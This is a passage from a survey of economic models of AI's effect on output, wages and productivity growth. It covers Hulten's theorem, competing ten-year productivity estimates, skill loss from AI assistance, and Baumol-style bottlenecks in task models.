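The results also depend on the assumption that AI learns only from people in work. If it also improved by 10 per cent a year without them, the economy would still reach a plateau, but with only 57 per cent of people employed. If it improved on its own faster than it decayed, there would be no plateau. Under their assumptions, Wang and Wong find that governments should subsidise jobs exposed to AI, because each employed worker also helps improve a system that everyone uses.

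### Advisers, colleagues and judgement

Much office work stalls when workers meet problems they cannot solve. Ide and Talamàs (2023) model this in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*. Each person has a knowledge level between 0 and 1, which is the share of problems they can solve. A worker who gets stuck can ask a more knowledgeable person, called a solver, and each question takes up a fraction h of the solver's time. With h = 0.5, one solver can support four workers whose knowledge is 0.5, because each of them asks for help half the time. If the solver's knowledge is 0.9, the five people produce 3.6 units together, compared with 2.9 if they worked separately.

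Ide and Talamàs then add AI agents, all with the same knowledge. Co-pilot agents can only answer questions. Autonomous agents can also do jobs themselves, alone or with help from a human solver.

Even with co-pilots, output in this model can never exceed one unit per person, because only people take on jobs, each job takes one person's full time, and a successful job yields one unit. In Ide and Talamàs's illustrative example, where knowledge is spread evenly across the population and h = 0.5, people produce 0.69 units each without AI, so even a co-pilot that could answer almost every question would raise output by at most 44 per cent. The limit is this low partly because AI advice makes jobs more likely to succeed but never quicker, whereas most studies of AI assistants measure gains in speed.

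Autonomous AI removes the ceiling on output, because every extra unit of computing power is an extra producer. People's earnings are still limited, because even the most knowledgeable person, who helps AI agents with the problems they cannot solve, has time to answer only a limited number of questions. That person earns at most 1 ÷ h, or 2 units. These results assume that there is always more work to do. In an extension where computing power exceeds the available work, everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed.

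Total output is higher with autonomous AI, but the least knowledgeable people do better with co-pilots. In the example, if the AI's knowledge is 0.85, a person with no knowledge earns 0.36 without AI and 0.43 with autonomous AI. An autonomous AI's advice is expensive because the same agent could be doing a job instead. A co-pilot can only advise, so when computing power is plentiful its advice is almost free, and the same person earns at least 0.85. The most knowledgeable people do better with autonomous AI, which does routine work for them, than with co-pilots, which compete with them as advisers. Ide and Talamàs therefore warn that rules limiting AI's autonomy would reduce inequality but also lower output.

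*The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) models work as a series of improvements to a task. It separates the skill of carrying out an improvement from the judgement that one is worth making. Tools such as computers and AI substitute for this skill, but the ability to spot an opportunity always becomes more valuable as the tools get better. For example, when an AI assistant makes drafting much easier for a translator, noticing that a contract needs a different tone in Japanese becomes more valuable. In this model, the value of better AI depends on how many good opportunities people notice.

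Agrawal and colleagues use the distinction to explain why studies disagree about AI and inequality. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) summarises their result that better AI first narrows the differences between people, because it makes up for weak skills, and then widens them again as differences in judgement matter more.

### Help that weakens the helper's partner

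*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also concludes that the lasting human contribution is judgement, by which it means knowing what to want and being able to check the result. It adds that people must deliberately maintain the ability to check. Models that assume a fixed supply of human skill leave out this need for maintenance.

In the model by Aouad and colleagues, people produce output with effort, skill and AI assistance, and they choose how much effort to make. If a person's skill is fixed, better AI does not reduce their productivity. As the AI improves, the person works less and output stays the same, until AI and skill together are high enough that effort is no longer worthwhile. Beyond that point, the person makes no effort and output rises with the AI. But skill also depends on effort, because people learn by working and forget what they do not practise.

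For example, suppose output is the square root of the sum of effort, skill and AI assistance, and people work until that sum reaches 2. Skill is either 0 or 1. An unskilled person becomes skilled at a rate of 0.1 plus their effort, and a skilled person loses the skill at a rate of 1.

| AI assistance | Share of people who are skilled | Average output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 1.41 |
| 1.0 | 52% | 1.41 |
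| 1.7 | 29% | 1.48 |
| 2.0 | 9% | 1.44 |
| 2.2 | 9% | 1.51 |

When AI quality is between 1.7 and 2.0, improving it lowers output in the long run, even though it would immediately help any given person. Unskilled people have almost stopped practising, so few of them ever become skilled. Beyond 2.0 nobody makes any effort, so better AI can't reduce practice any further, and output rises with AI quality alone. Aouad and colleagues prove that, with two skill levels, output rises, falls and rises again as AI improves if practice matters enough for learning and people forget quickly enough. They expect this pattern more for new and advanced skills than for basic ones, which people rarely lose.

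The dip in the example is small, and output never drops below its level without AI. With other production functions, the loss from a better AI can be arbitrarily large, so we can't judge from the mathematics how much to worry. The best evidence Aouad and colleagues cite is a randomised trial in which software developers learned a new programming library. Those with AI were not significantly faster, and they scored 17 per cent lower on a later test of understanding. Developers who asked the AI conceptual questions or adapted its suggestions by hand kept their skills, while those who delegated the work to it did not.

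Unreliable AI can lower productivity even if workers' skills don't change. Suppose a job is worth 1 if it gets done and 0 if it doesn't, and doing it takes effort that the person values at 0.2. The person must decide whether to do it before knowing if the AI has succeeded. If the AI succeeds 79 per cent of the time, the person does the job anyway and output is 1. If it succeeds 81 per cent of the time, the person leaves the job to the AI and average output falls to 0.81. The person is slightly better off because they saved the effort, but an employer or customer who wanted the job done is not. More generally, whether more capable but unreliable AI lowers output depends on how quickly the returns to extra input diminish.

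In a version of the model where people also differ in how well they can judge AI output, the workforce can split into two groups. Those who start with an advantage put in more effort and become more skilled, while the others fall further behind. Average skill could then stay stable even as the shortage of people able to check AI output grows.

### Workers who build AI, and firms that choose how to use it

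In all of these models except Wang and Wong's, AI capability is set outside the economy. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, treat AI as a product that takes labour to make. In their economy, AI can replace some workers, such as translators and routine programmers. Others, such as machine-learning engineers, can build AI, and the rest, such as nurses and managers, are in neither group.

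Firms use no AI until its productivity passes a threshold. Above that threshold, workers gradually move into building AI, and above a second, higher one, AI does all the replaceable work in the rest of the economy. Between the two thresholds, the wages of replaceable workers fall in absolute terms, AI builders' wages rise faster than GDP, and other workers' wages rise in line with GDP. If builders and replaceable workers are equally important in making AI, and each has a share of 0.3 in other production, AI productivity has to rise by 73 per cent to get from the first threshold to the second, and builders' wages triple relative to those of replaceable workers.

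Output in this model keeps rising as long as AI improves, but much more slowly than AI productivity. With the same shares, doubling AI productivity after the second threshold raises output by 23 per cent, because people who cannot be replaced still do most of the remaining work. A monopoly producer of AI would charge more, which would slow the transition and lower both output and wage inequality.

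Jackson and Kanik decide in advance which workers AI can replace, much as Qian and Liu use separate models for AI that helps and AI that produces. In practice, a firm can often choose whether to use AI to help workers or to replace them. In *Occupations, Tasks and Generative AI*, Lennox and Dixon (2026) let firms choose for each task between a person alone, a person with AI, and equipment with AI and no person. Their model of Australia has 45 industries and 97 occupations. The potential gain from AI varies randomly across tasks, and the averages reflect official scores of how far AI could help or replace people in each occupation.

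In the long run, which Lennox and Dixon take to be about two decades, firms use AI to help people with 46.7 per cent of the tasks people used to do, and automate 9.1 per cent. GDP is 29.8 per cent higher, but consumption rises by only 16.2 per cent because the country has to invest more to equip the automated tasks. Faster work on individual tasks accounts for about a third of the GDP gain, so an estimate based only on time saved at work would miss most of it. The rest comes from extra capital and from workers moving to different activities. The total gain is about three times the direct gain, compared with one and a half times in the Solow model.

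The size of the gain depends heavily on how many tasks AI helps with enormously, which is hard to measure. Changing the spread of gains to allow more of these extreme cases roughly doubles the effect on GDP, while changing the usual elasticities of substitution matters much less. Lennox and Dixon compare the economy before and after AI without tracing the path between, so their result is a level effect by construction. They also hold total employment fixed, so their model cannot produce job losses on the scale that Wang and Wong predict.

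| Model | Where AI enters | What stays scarce | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, task complementarity | Raises what people produce in an hour | Capital at first, then human efficiency | Output settles at a higher level, and wages catch up as capital grows |
| Wang and Wong | Learns from workers, helps them and can replace them | Workers to learn from | In the calibration, productivity is 4.7 times as high and employment 23% lower; other parameters give endless growth or no AI |
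| Ide and Talamàs, co-pilot | Answers workers' questions | Human time | Output reaches a ceiling, at most 44% higher in the example |
| Ide and Talamàs, autonomous AI | Answers questions and does jobs | Computing power for output, human time for wages | Output grows with computing power, while wages have a limit |
| Agrawal and colleagues | Replaces skill in carrying out work | Judgement about what is worth doing | Gains depend on the opportunities people notice |
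| Aouad and colleagues | Replaces effort | Practice, which maintains skill | Productivity can rise, fall and rise again as AI improves |
| Jackson and Kanik | Replaces some workers and needs others to build it | AI builders and workers whom AI cannot replace | Output keeps rising with AI productivity, but more slowly |
| Lennox and Dixon | Helps or replaces people, whichever is cheaper for the task | Labour, and investment to equip automated tasks | GDP is 30% higher and consumption 16% higher |

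## From faster tasks to a larger economy

Experiments measure how AI affects single tasks, such as writing a web server or answering a customer. To turn those results into a forecast for a whole economy, many economists use a theorem that Charles Hulten published in 1978. It combines each task's share of total spending with how much AI lowers the task's cost. Forecasts based on the theorem range from less than 1 per cent to about 20 per cent of extra productivity over ten years, and nearly all of that range comes from different estimates of these two numbers.

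### Hulten's theorem

Suppose a publisher spends $100 on a batch of books: $50 on writing, $25 on printing, $15 on delivery and $10 on editing. If AI makes editing 10 per cent cheaper and the publisher changes nothing else, the batch costs $99. The same books now take 1 per cent fewer inputs, so TFP rises by about 1 per cent. This is editing's share of the total cost (10 per cent) multiplied by the saving on editing (10 per cent).

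The publisher saves only a little extra by buying more editing and cutting back elsewhere. The old mix was already the cheapest, and a small move away from it hardly changes the total cost, just as the ground is almost level near the bottom of a valley. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5, the best new mix lowers the cost by 1.02 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

Savings on several tasks add up. For small changes, therefore,

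growth in TFP = sum over all tasks of (cost share × cost saving)

The theorem extends this to a whole economy. If markets are competitive and the workers and machines that editing no longer needs can earn as much elsewhere, the economy behaves like one large publisher that has already found its cheapest mix of inputs.

The formula does not depend on how a task became cheaper. An editor who works faster with AI raises TFP as much as a program that replaces the editor, if both cut the cost of editing by the same amount, although the effects on wages differ. Automating a task may not raise productivity right away. Jones and Tonetti point out that when machines improve gradually, firms switch from people to machines at the moment the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because the cost of the task then falls as machines improve, which they do much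 faster than people.

The formula also shows why a dramatic result in one experiment may matter little to the economy. No cost can fall by more than 100 per cent. If editing became free and the publisher kept the same mix, the batch would still cost $90, and TFP would rise by 11 per cent.

### Acemoglu's estimate

Acemoglu starts with a study by Eloundou and colleagues, who judged for each task in a US database of occupations whether AI could make it significantly faster. These exposed tasks account for 19.9 per cent of GDP. But Svanberg and colleagues estimated that using AI would be cost-effective for only 23 per cent of the tasks that computer vision could do. Acemoglu applies that figure to all exposed tasks, which leaves 4.6 per cent of GDP.

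Acemoglu estimates the labour saving at 27 per cent, the average from two experiments, one with customer service workers (14 per cent) and one with professional writers (40 per cent). Labour makes up a little over half the cost of these tasks, so their total cost falls by 14.4 per cent. Multiplying 4.6 per cent by 14.4 per cent gives a TFP gain of 0.66 per cent over ten years. Even if AI did the human part of these tasks at no cost, the formula would give a gain of only about 2.5 per cent.

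Acemoglu then lowers the estimate to 0.53 per cent. The experiments covered work in which success is easy to recognise, and he assumes smaller savings on tasks that depend heavily on context and have no clear measure of success for AI to learn from.

GDP rises by more than TFP because investors add capital, as in the Solow model. With a capital share of 0.4, a TFP gain of 0.53 to 0.66 per cent raises GDP by 0.9 to 1.1 per cent once capital has fully adjusted. Acemoglu's range is 0.9 to 1.6 per cent, and the upper end requires a stronger investment boom.

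### Why other estimates are larger

Aghion and Bunel (2024) use the same formula in *AI and Growth* and get a gain ten times as large. They multiply an exposed share of 60 per cent by a profitable share of 50 per cent, a labour saving of 40 per cent and a labour share of 57 per cent, which gives 6.8 per cent over ten years, or 0.68 percentage points a year. Their exposed share makes the largest difference. Substituting it alone into Acemoglu's calculation would raise his 0.66 per cent to 2.0 per cent, while their profitable share alone would raise it to 1.4 per cent and their labour saving alone to 1.0 per cent.

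About half of the gap (in proportional terms) therefore comes from exposure, which is also the hardest input to compare. The 60 per cent exposure figure comes from Pizzinelli and colleagues, who looked at the abilities that work requires instead of at tasks. Studies that rate individual tasks find 18.5 to 19.9 per cent. The 60 per cent figure is also not weighted by GDP, and Aghion and Bunel assume that weighting would make little difference.

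Aghion and Bunel have a better case on profitability. Keeping the profitable share at 23 per cent for a decade means assuming that AI gets no cheaper. They cite evidence that the cost of computing has fallen by 22 per cent a year, and at that rate Svanberg and colleagues project a profitable share of about 50 per cent after ten years. If costs halved every year, it would be about 80 per cent.

The larger labour saving comes mostly from including Peng and colleagues' Copilot experiment, which Acemoglu left out because the task was so narrow. Aghion and Bunel get a range of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year by using the lowest and then the highest plausible value of every input. Their comparison with electricity and computers, which does not use Hulten's theorem, gives 0.8 to 1.3.

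In *Miracle or Myth?*, the OECD's economists estimate that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to American TFP growth. They assume that AI makes exposed tasks 30 per cent more productive and that either 23 or 40 per cent of firms adopt it within ten years, based on how fast firms took up earlier technologies. The lower case uses almost the same saving as Acemoglu and, by coincidence, the same 23 per cent figure, yet its result is nearly four times his.

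One reason is that the OECD paper does not multiply the gain by the labour share. It argues that a worker who finishes sooner also frees a computer and a desk sooner, so the saving applies to capital too. This nearly doubles the estimate. The assumption seems reasonable for office equipment, which people use only while they work, but less so for other capital.

The other reason is that firms buy from each other. Suppose steelmakers sell $50 of steel to carmakers, who sell $100 of cars to the public. GDP is $100, but total sales are $150. If both industries need 1 per cent less of everything they use, TFP rises by 1.5 per cent, because cheaper steel makes cars cheaper on top of the carmakers' own saving. Hulten's theorem accounts for this by weighting each industry's productivity gain by its sales divided by GDP, and these weights add up to more than 1.

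Later OECD work shows how much the result depends on what a country produces. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) estimates that AI could speed up 50 to 80 per cent of tasks in finance, information technology, media and professional services, but only about 10 to 30 per cent in farming, mining and construction. The most exposed industries make up about a quarter of the American economy and about 15 per cent of the Japanese, Italian and German ones. Projected labour productivity gains are 0.4 to 1.3 points a year for the United States and Britain and 0.2 to 0.8 for Italy and Japan. The newest estimate, from *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026), is a gain of up to 0.9 points a year in American TFP.

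Others use the framework too. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) counts a job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its activities. Anthropic has applied Hulten's theorem to the tasks people bring to its Claude models.

### Speed gains and cost savings

The highest of these estimates, 20 per cent, comes from *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025). The estimate rests on an experiment in which more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did realistic work tasks, either alone or with one of thirteen language models. They earned $15 for an acceptable result and another $15 for a good one. People with AI earned 81 per cent more basic pay per minute, and each year of progress in the models cut the time per task by about 8 per cent.

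Merali extends that trend by five years, to the middle of the coming decade. People with AI start out 1.813 times as fast as people without it. Dividing by 0.92 five times makes them 2.75 times as fast, a gain of 175 per cent. Merali multiplies the exposed share (19.9 per cent) by this gain and by the labour share (57 per cent), which also gives 19.9 per cent.

Basic pay was fixed per task, so the 175 per cent rise in pay per minute is a gain in speed. Hulten's formula uses a cost saving instead. Someone who works 2.75 times as fast needs 36 per cent of the old time, a saving of 64 per cent. The formula then gives 0.199 × 0.64 × 0.57, or about 7 per cent.

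The higher number, Merali's estimate of a nearly 20 per cent saving, cannot be right. The exposed labour accounts for 0.199 × 0.57, or 11.3 per cent, of all costs, so the saving would be only 11.3 per cent even if people did this work in no time.

Mixing time savings with increases in output is a serious problem only for gains as large as Merali's. The *Supplemental Appendix* to the 2026 paper by Filippucci, Gal and Schief notes that earlier estimates averaged the two as if they were the same. Across the seven experiments the appendix reviews, the average gain is 37 per cent as originally reported, 57 per cent when all the gains are expressed as extra output, and about 33 per cent when they are expressed as time saved. Using consistent units would change Acemoglu's estimate from 27 per cent to 26, and Aghion and Bunel's from 40 to 39.

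Merali's choice of the midpoint has the opposite effect, understating the gain. The total gain after ten years depends on the tools people have in year ten, when the same trend implies a time saving of 76 per cent. Using that figure would raise the corrected total from about 7 per cent to 8.6 per cent.

| Estimate | Exposed share | Part of it that uses AI | Gain per task | Share of cost it applies to | TFP gain over ten years |
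|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 19.9% | 23% | 27% | 53% | 0.66% |
| *Miracle or Myth?*, low adoption | 36% | 23% | 30% | 100% | 2.5% |
| *Miracle or Myth?*, high adoption | 50% | 40% | 30% | 100% | 6% |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 57% | 6.8% |
| Merali, as published | 19.9% | 100% | 175% | 57% | 19.9% |
| Merali, with a cost saving | 19.9% | 100% | 64% | 57% | 7.2% |

The exposed shares for *Miracle or Myth?* are worked back from its results and include the effect of firms buying from each other.

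Even the corrected figure is eleven times Acemoglu's. More of that gap comes from dropping the profitability condition (a factor of 4.3) than from the larger time saving (a factor of 2.4). Merali drops the condition because running a language model costs very little compared with a professional's wage. That is probably true, but firms also have to reorganise work around AI and check what it produces. With Aghion and Bunel's profitable share of 50 per cent, the corrected total would be 3.6 per cent.

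The experiment also suggests that better models helped almost entirely by making people faster. On analytical tasks, the grades of people with AI averaged about 4.3 out of 7 whichever model they used, while the best models working alone scored above 6. People improved the drafts of weak models but worsened those of the strongest. AI also helped much less on tasks that needed several software tools, raising total pay by $0.34 a minute, compared with $1.58 on analytical tasks. However, participants had only a text chat, and later systems can operate such tools themselves.

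### Inputs from 2023

Hulten's theorem needs few assumptions about AI, but the numbers economists put into it describe old tools. Eloundou and colleagues rated tasks by what the language models of 2023 could do, alone or with extra software built around them. Six of the seven experiments in the appendix used tools from 2022 or 2023, and the customer service data are from 2020 and 2021.

AI has since become far more capable than those tools. Even at the older rate of one doubling every seven months, METR's time horizons would have grown more than fortyfold between March 2023 and May 2026. So the share of tasks that AI can speed up and the saving on each are both likely to be higher than these estimates assume, at least for work done on a computer.

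Acemoglu's formula can give a much larger TFP gain with updated inputs. With the top of Aghion and Bunel's ranges for exposure (68 per cent) and profitability (80 per cent), and the 76 per cent time saving that Merali's trend implies for year ten, the gain is about 24 per cent, some 35 times Acemoglu's estimate of 0.66 per cent. This is an illustration, not a forecast, since nobody has measured a time saving that large across two thirds of an economy's tasks. But it shows why Acemoglu's estimate is a poor guide to what AI can do by late 2026.

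### Where the theorem fails

The theorem is exact only for small changes, because a task's cost share shifts when the task becomes much cheaper. If tasks are complements (σ below 1), people spend a smaller share of their money on the cheaper task, so further savings on it matter less. If tasks are good substitutes, spending moves towards the cheaper task and the gain grows.

The economists David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi built a model that follows these changing shares, and the OECD authors use a version of it. In its simplest form, with g for the logarithm of the productivity gain in one group of tasks and s for that group's cost share,

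growth in TFP ≈ s × g + ½ × (σ − 1) × s × (1 − s) × g²

The first term is Hulten's, and the second corrects for the change in shares. At σ = 1 the shares stay fixed and the correction is zero. For a 10 per cent gain the correction is tiny at any ordinary σ. For Merali's 2.75-fold gain it is large, and the exact results for exposed labour with a cost share of 11.3 per cent are:

| σ | TFP gain |
|---|---|
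| 0 | 7.8% |
| 0.5 | 9.7% |
| 1 | 12.2% |
| 2 | 19.9% |

Merali's published figure is thus correct for an economy with σ = 2, where customers respond to cheaper consulting by shifting much of their spending to it. Task models of AI usually put σ below 1, which suggests a figure between 8 and 12 per cent.

For past changes, economists can avoid guessing σ by applying the formula year by year with each year's actual shares. In an extreme example from *Miracle or Myth?*, the TFP of American computer and electronics manufacturing rose about ninefold between 1995 and 2007, while the industry's share of the economy fell from 2.2 to 1.7 per cent. Yearly shares in that range imply that the industry added 4 to 5 per cent to national TFP over the period. Applying the formula once, with the 1995 share and an 89 per cent cost saving, would give only 2 per cent. Forecasters cannot use the year-by-year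 method because they do not know the future shares.

The size of the gain also depends on whether workers can move between industries. Suppose productivity doubles in half of the economy and σ is 0.5. TFP rises by 37 per cent if workers can move to the other half, where their work is now more valuable, but by only 33 per cent if they stay where they are. The *Supplemental Appendix* proves that keeping workers in the industries that are improving fastest lowers the total gain, because the prices of those industries' products then have to fall further for the extra output to sell.

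The formula also leaves out gains from new tasks, because they have no old cost share. For example, translating every customer review into twenty languages used to cost more than it was worth, so nobody did it. If AI makes it cheap, people gain something, but the formula multiplies the saving by a share of zero. Estimates of this kind would therefore be too low if new products and services turn out to be important. Acemoglu adds that some new tasks, such as designing algorithms to manipulate people online, could raise GDP while making people worse off.

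Finally, the theorem assumes that prices equal costs. A firm with market power may charge $1.50 for something that costs $1 to make, and it sells less than a competitive firm would. If AI leads workers and machines worth 1 per cent of GDP to move from competitive industries to firms like this one, output rises by 0.5 per cent of GDP even though no task has become cheaper. That is almost as much as Acemoglu's entire estimate. A move in the other direction would lower output by the same amount.

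Aghion and Bunel worry more about the loss. They say large technology companies first raised American productivity growth, then discouraged new firms from entering by dominating whole sectors. A few large companies, including some of the same ones, already control much of the data and computing power for AI, so they could discourage new firms sooner this time.

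## How tasks that AI does not speed up limit the total gain

Hulten's theorem adds up the savings on the tasks that AI improves. As those savings grow, the total gain depends more on the tasks that AI does not speed up. A publisher whose editing, printing and delivery cost nothing still has to pay the author and wait for the book to be written. Jones points out that people have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive, because someone still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

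How much the tasks that AI does not speed up limit the total gain depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. It also depends on whether workers can move from the tasks that AI speeds up to the others, which can matter as much as σ does.

### Workers who stay and workers who move

Suppose a fraction s of all spending goes to tasks that AI will speed up, and the rest goes to tasks that it won't. X_fast and X_slow are the amounts of each kind of work, in units that make both equal to 1 before AI arrives. If σ is constant, output relative to its starting level is

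Y = [(1 − s) × X_slow^((σ − 1)/σ) + s × X_fast^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

At σ = 0.5, both exponents are −1 and the formula becomes

Y = 1 / [(1 − s)/X_slow + s/X_fast]

The average speed of a journey follows the same rule. Even if a driver could cover a third of the distance instantly, the rest would still take two thirds of the original time, so the average speed would rise by only 50 per cent. *AI与我们的经济未来* (Jones, 2026), a Chinese translation of Jones's article on AI and growth, uses this example to explain weak links. According to an author's note, Jones has been on leave from Stanford since 30 June 2026 to work for the AI company Anthropic.

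If AI makes the fast tasks m times as productive and everyone stays in the same job, X_fast rises to m and X_slow remains 1. The output multiplier is then

1 / [(1 − s) + s/m]

With s at one third and m at 10, the economy has ten times as much of some kinds of work and no more of the others, and output is 1.43 times as large. Moving some workers to the slow tasks would help. If a fraction x of all workers does the fast tasks, where x was s at the start, then X_fast is m × x/s and X_slow is (1 − x)/(1 − s). Putting these into the formula gives

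1/Y = (1 − s)²/(1 − x) + s²/(m × x)

Output is highest when x/(1 − x) equals s/(1 − s) divided by the square root of m, and the multiplier at that point is

1 / [(1 − s) + s/√m]²

In the example, the share of workers on the fast tasks falls from 33 to 14 per cent. The economy gets about four times as much fast work instead of ten times, but 30 per cent more slow work. Output is 1.68 times as large.

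| Productivity of the fast tasks (a third of spending, σ = 0.5) | Output multiplier if workers stay | Output multiplier if workers move | Workers left on the fast tasks after moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.20 | 1.23 | 26% |
| 10 times | 1.43 | 1.68 | 14% |
| 100 times | 1.49 | 2.04 | 5% |
| No limit | 1.50 | 2.25 | 0% |

For any σ below 1, the multiplier is

- [(1 − s) + s × m^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1)) if workers stay
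- [(1 − s) + s × m^(σ − 1)]^(−1/(1 − σ)) if workers move

The figures that assume workers stay in their occupations apply to the first months or years after a new tool arrives, because a bookkeeper cannot become a nurse in a few weeks. Over a decade or two, people retrain and school-leavers choose other careers, so the figures that assume workers change occupations are a better guide to where output settles.

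Capital also catches up with the higher output over that time, as in the Solow model. If every task uses people and machines in the same proportions and the capital share is 0.4, the multiplier eventually grows from 1.68 to 2.37, and the ceiling rises from 2.25 to 3.86.

### Unlimited software and unlimited office work

In the March 2026 version of their paper, Jones and Tonetti ask how much GDP would rise if AI did certain tasks with infinite productivity and the output of every other task stayed the same. In this case, workers stay in their current tasks, and GDP would be multiplied by [1/(1 − s)]^(σ/(1 − σ)).

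Software makes up about 2 per cent of American GDP, so unlimited software would add about 2 per cent to output at σ = 0.5. That share is for the publishing industry, which includes software companies but not programmers who write software for employers in other industries, such as banks. Including them would raise the gain roughly in proportion to the share, so the gain would still be small.

Jones and Tonetti's second example is all cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do at a computer. They count it as half of labour income, or a third of GDP. With σ = 0.3, they put the gain from automating it without limit at 18 per cent, although their formula gives 19.

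| σ | Unlimited software, workers stay | Unlimited software, workers move | Unlimited cognitive work, workers stay | Unlimited cognitive work, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 2.6% | 11% | 66% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 2.9% | 19% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 4.1% | 50% | 125% |
| 0.75 | 6.2% | 8.4% | 238% | 406% |
| 1 | No limit | No limit | No limit | No limit |

The columns for workers who move assume that machines and buildings move with them, but automating cognitive work would free only people. If all of those people moved to other work, with no extra machines or buildings, the gain at σ = 0.3 would be 48 per cent, still two and a half times the gain if they stayed where they were.

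At σ = 1, output has no ceiling. It rises by a factor of m^s, so every eightfold rise in the productivity of a third of the economy doubles output, however many such rises have come before. People keep spending a third of their income on the improved tasks even as these become almost free, so each further improvement is as valuable as the last. When σ is below 1, that share shrinks. If σ were 1, making even one small task, such as spell-checking, infinitely productive would make total output infinite, which Jones and Tonetti regard as a reason to believe that σ is lower.

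Their own value of σ seems to have fallen since March. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a critical post from July, quotes a value of 0.2. In the article that Conversable Economist summarises, Jones calculates that replacing all cognitive labour, which the article treats as half of all inputs, would raise GDP by 19 per cent. That result also fits σ = 0.2, whereas σ = 0.3 would give 35 per cent.

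The National Bureau of Economic Research published the newest version of the paper, *Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), in November. According to Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, the new version reports that making tasks worth 1 per cent of GDP ten times as productive raises output by less than 1 per cent, but making them a tenth as productive immediately cuts output by 68 per cent. Neely illustrates such failures with two from the same month. A new router at one radio facility in Arkansas led to a halt in flights across the United States, and a fault in Delta's system for calculating aircraft weight and balance delayed more than 1,000 flights.

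The 68 per cent loss assumes that workers stay in their tasks and that σ is 0.2, and it is very sensitive to both assumptions. If workers stayed but σ were 0.5, the loss would be 8 per cent. If σ were 0.2 but workers could move to the failing task, much as Delta's crews fell back on manual workarounds, the loss would be about 6 per cent. The asymmetry itself is a general feature of weak links, and Jones concludes from it that AI's harms could arrive faster than its benefits.

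### Baumol's cost disease

In Qian and Liu's helper model, output levels off because AI capability has an upper limit. When σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below 1, output levels off even if AI improves for ever. Suppose AI makes the tasks that account for a third of the economy 10 per cent more productive every year, σ is 0.5 and workers can move between tasks. This adds 3.2 percentage points to growth in the first year. After 24 years these tasks are ten times as productive but account for only 14 per cent of spending, so the same rate of improvement adds 1.3 points. After 48 years it adds less than half a point.

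Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s. In his best-known example, playing a string quartet takes as many musicians and as many minutes as it did two centuries ago. Concert halls must still pay players enough to keep them from leaving for industries where productivity has risen. Live music therefore becomes more expensive relative to manufactured goods, and people who want to keep listening spend a larger share of their income on it.

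*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones) applies the argument to AI and calls the slow tasks "bottlenecks". Jones and Tonetti conclude that if people always have to do some tasks, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at them. They assume a rate of 0.5 per cent a year because they have no measurement of it, which is well below today's growth of 2 per cent.

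The remaining tasks may be ones that machines could eventually do. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people will probably do for several more decades include running a kindergarten class, rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

### Automation and past growth

Jones and Tonetti also apply the task model to history. TFP in American private business grew by 1.2 per cent a year between 1950 and 2023. They estimate how much of this growth would have been lost if machines had kept improving but firms had given them no new tasks after 1950.

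Labour efficiency, E, grew by 2.3 per cent a year, which Jones and Tonetti attribute to automation rather than, as in a collaborator model, to people becoming better at their work. When machines take over tasks, the same workforce concentrates on fewer of them, and if tasks are complements, putting more people on each remaining task raises output. In Jones and Tonetti's data, the share of tasks that people still did fell from 67 per cent in 1950 to 19 per cent in 2023, or about 1.7 per cent a year. With σ at 0.3, each 1 per cent fall raises E by 1/(1 − σ), or 1.43 per cent. Automation therefore accounts for 2.4 points of annual growth in E, slightly more than the 2.3 per cent observed.

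This leaves about −0.1 points a year for everything else, including people getting better at particular tasks. A negative number is less surprising because the official figures count gains from education separately. Jones and Tonetti doubt that today's graduates, without a computer, are much better at writing essays or inverting matrices than graduates were in 1950.

If people barely improved, machines must have supplied the growth, getting better at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. If automation had stopped in 1950, machines would have improved at that speed on only a third of tasks. Capital's share of income, which was 42 per cent in 2023, would have fallen to almost nothing, for the same reason that the fast-improving tasks shrink in Baumol's account. TFP growth would have been about 1 point a year lower, a fall of at least 87 per cent. Farming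 would have lost 28 per cent of its TFP growth since 1950. Stopping automation in 1987 would have reduced later TFP growth by 57 per cent in car making, 50 per cent in both retail and software, and 20 per cent in the computer industry.

No statistical office records the share of tasks that have been automated, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches and summarises sources, to list 100 or more essential tasks in each sector and judge how far firms had automated each one, decade by decade. In their January 2026 draft, they called this step the key "weak link" in the results and warned that the numbers could change.

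Estimates of automation's share of past TFP growth have changed. In January, the estimate was that stopping automation in 1950 would have removed essentially all later TFP growth. The share was around half in Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a February talk, and 87 per cent in the March draft.

The March draft's results also depend heavily on ChatGPT's ratings. If the true rate of automation were half what the ratings imply, machines would have needed to improve only 0.1 points a year faster than people, and people and general improvements could explain 1.1 of the 1.2 points of TFP growth. Stopping automation might then have barely reduced that growth. The choice of σ matters less, but still considerably. The loss of growth is 57 per cent at σ = 0.1 and 134 per cent at σ = 0.5, which would mean that TFP fell.

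The task list is also limited to work that people already did in 1950, because Jones and Tonetti treat later inventions as new ways of doing old tasks. Their result is what the task model implies if the ratings are roughly right, and nobody has yet checked the ratings against independent records.

### Evidence on σ

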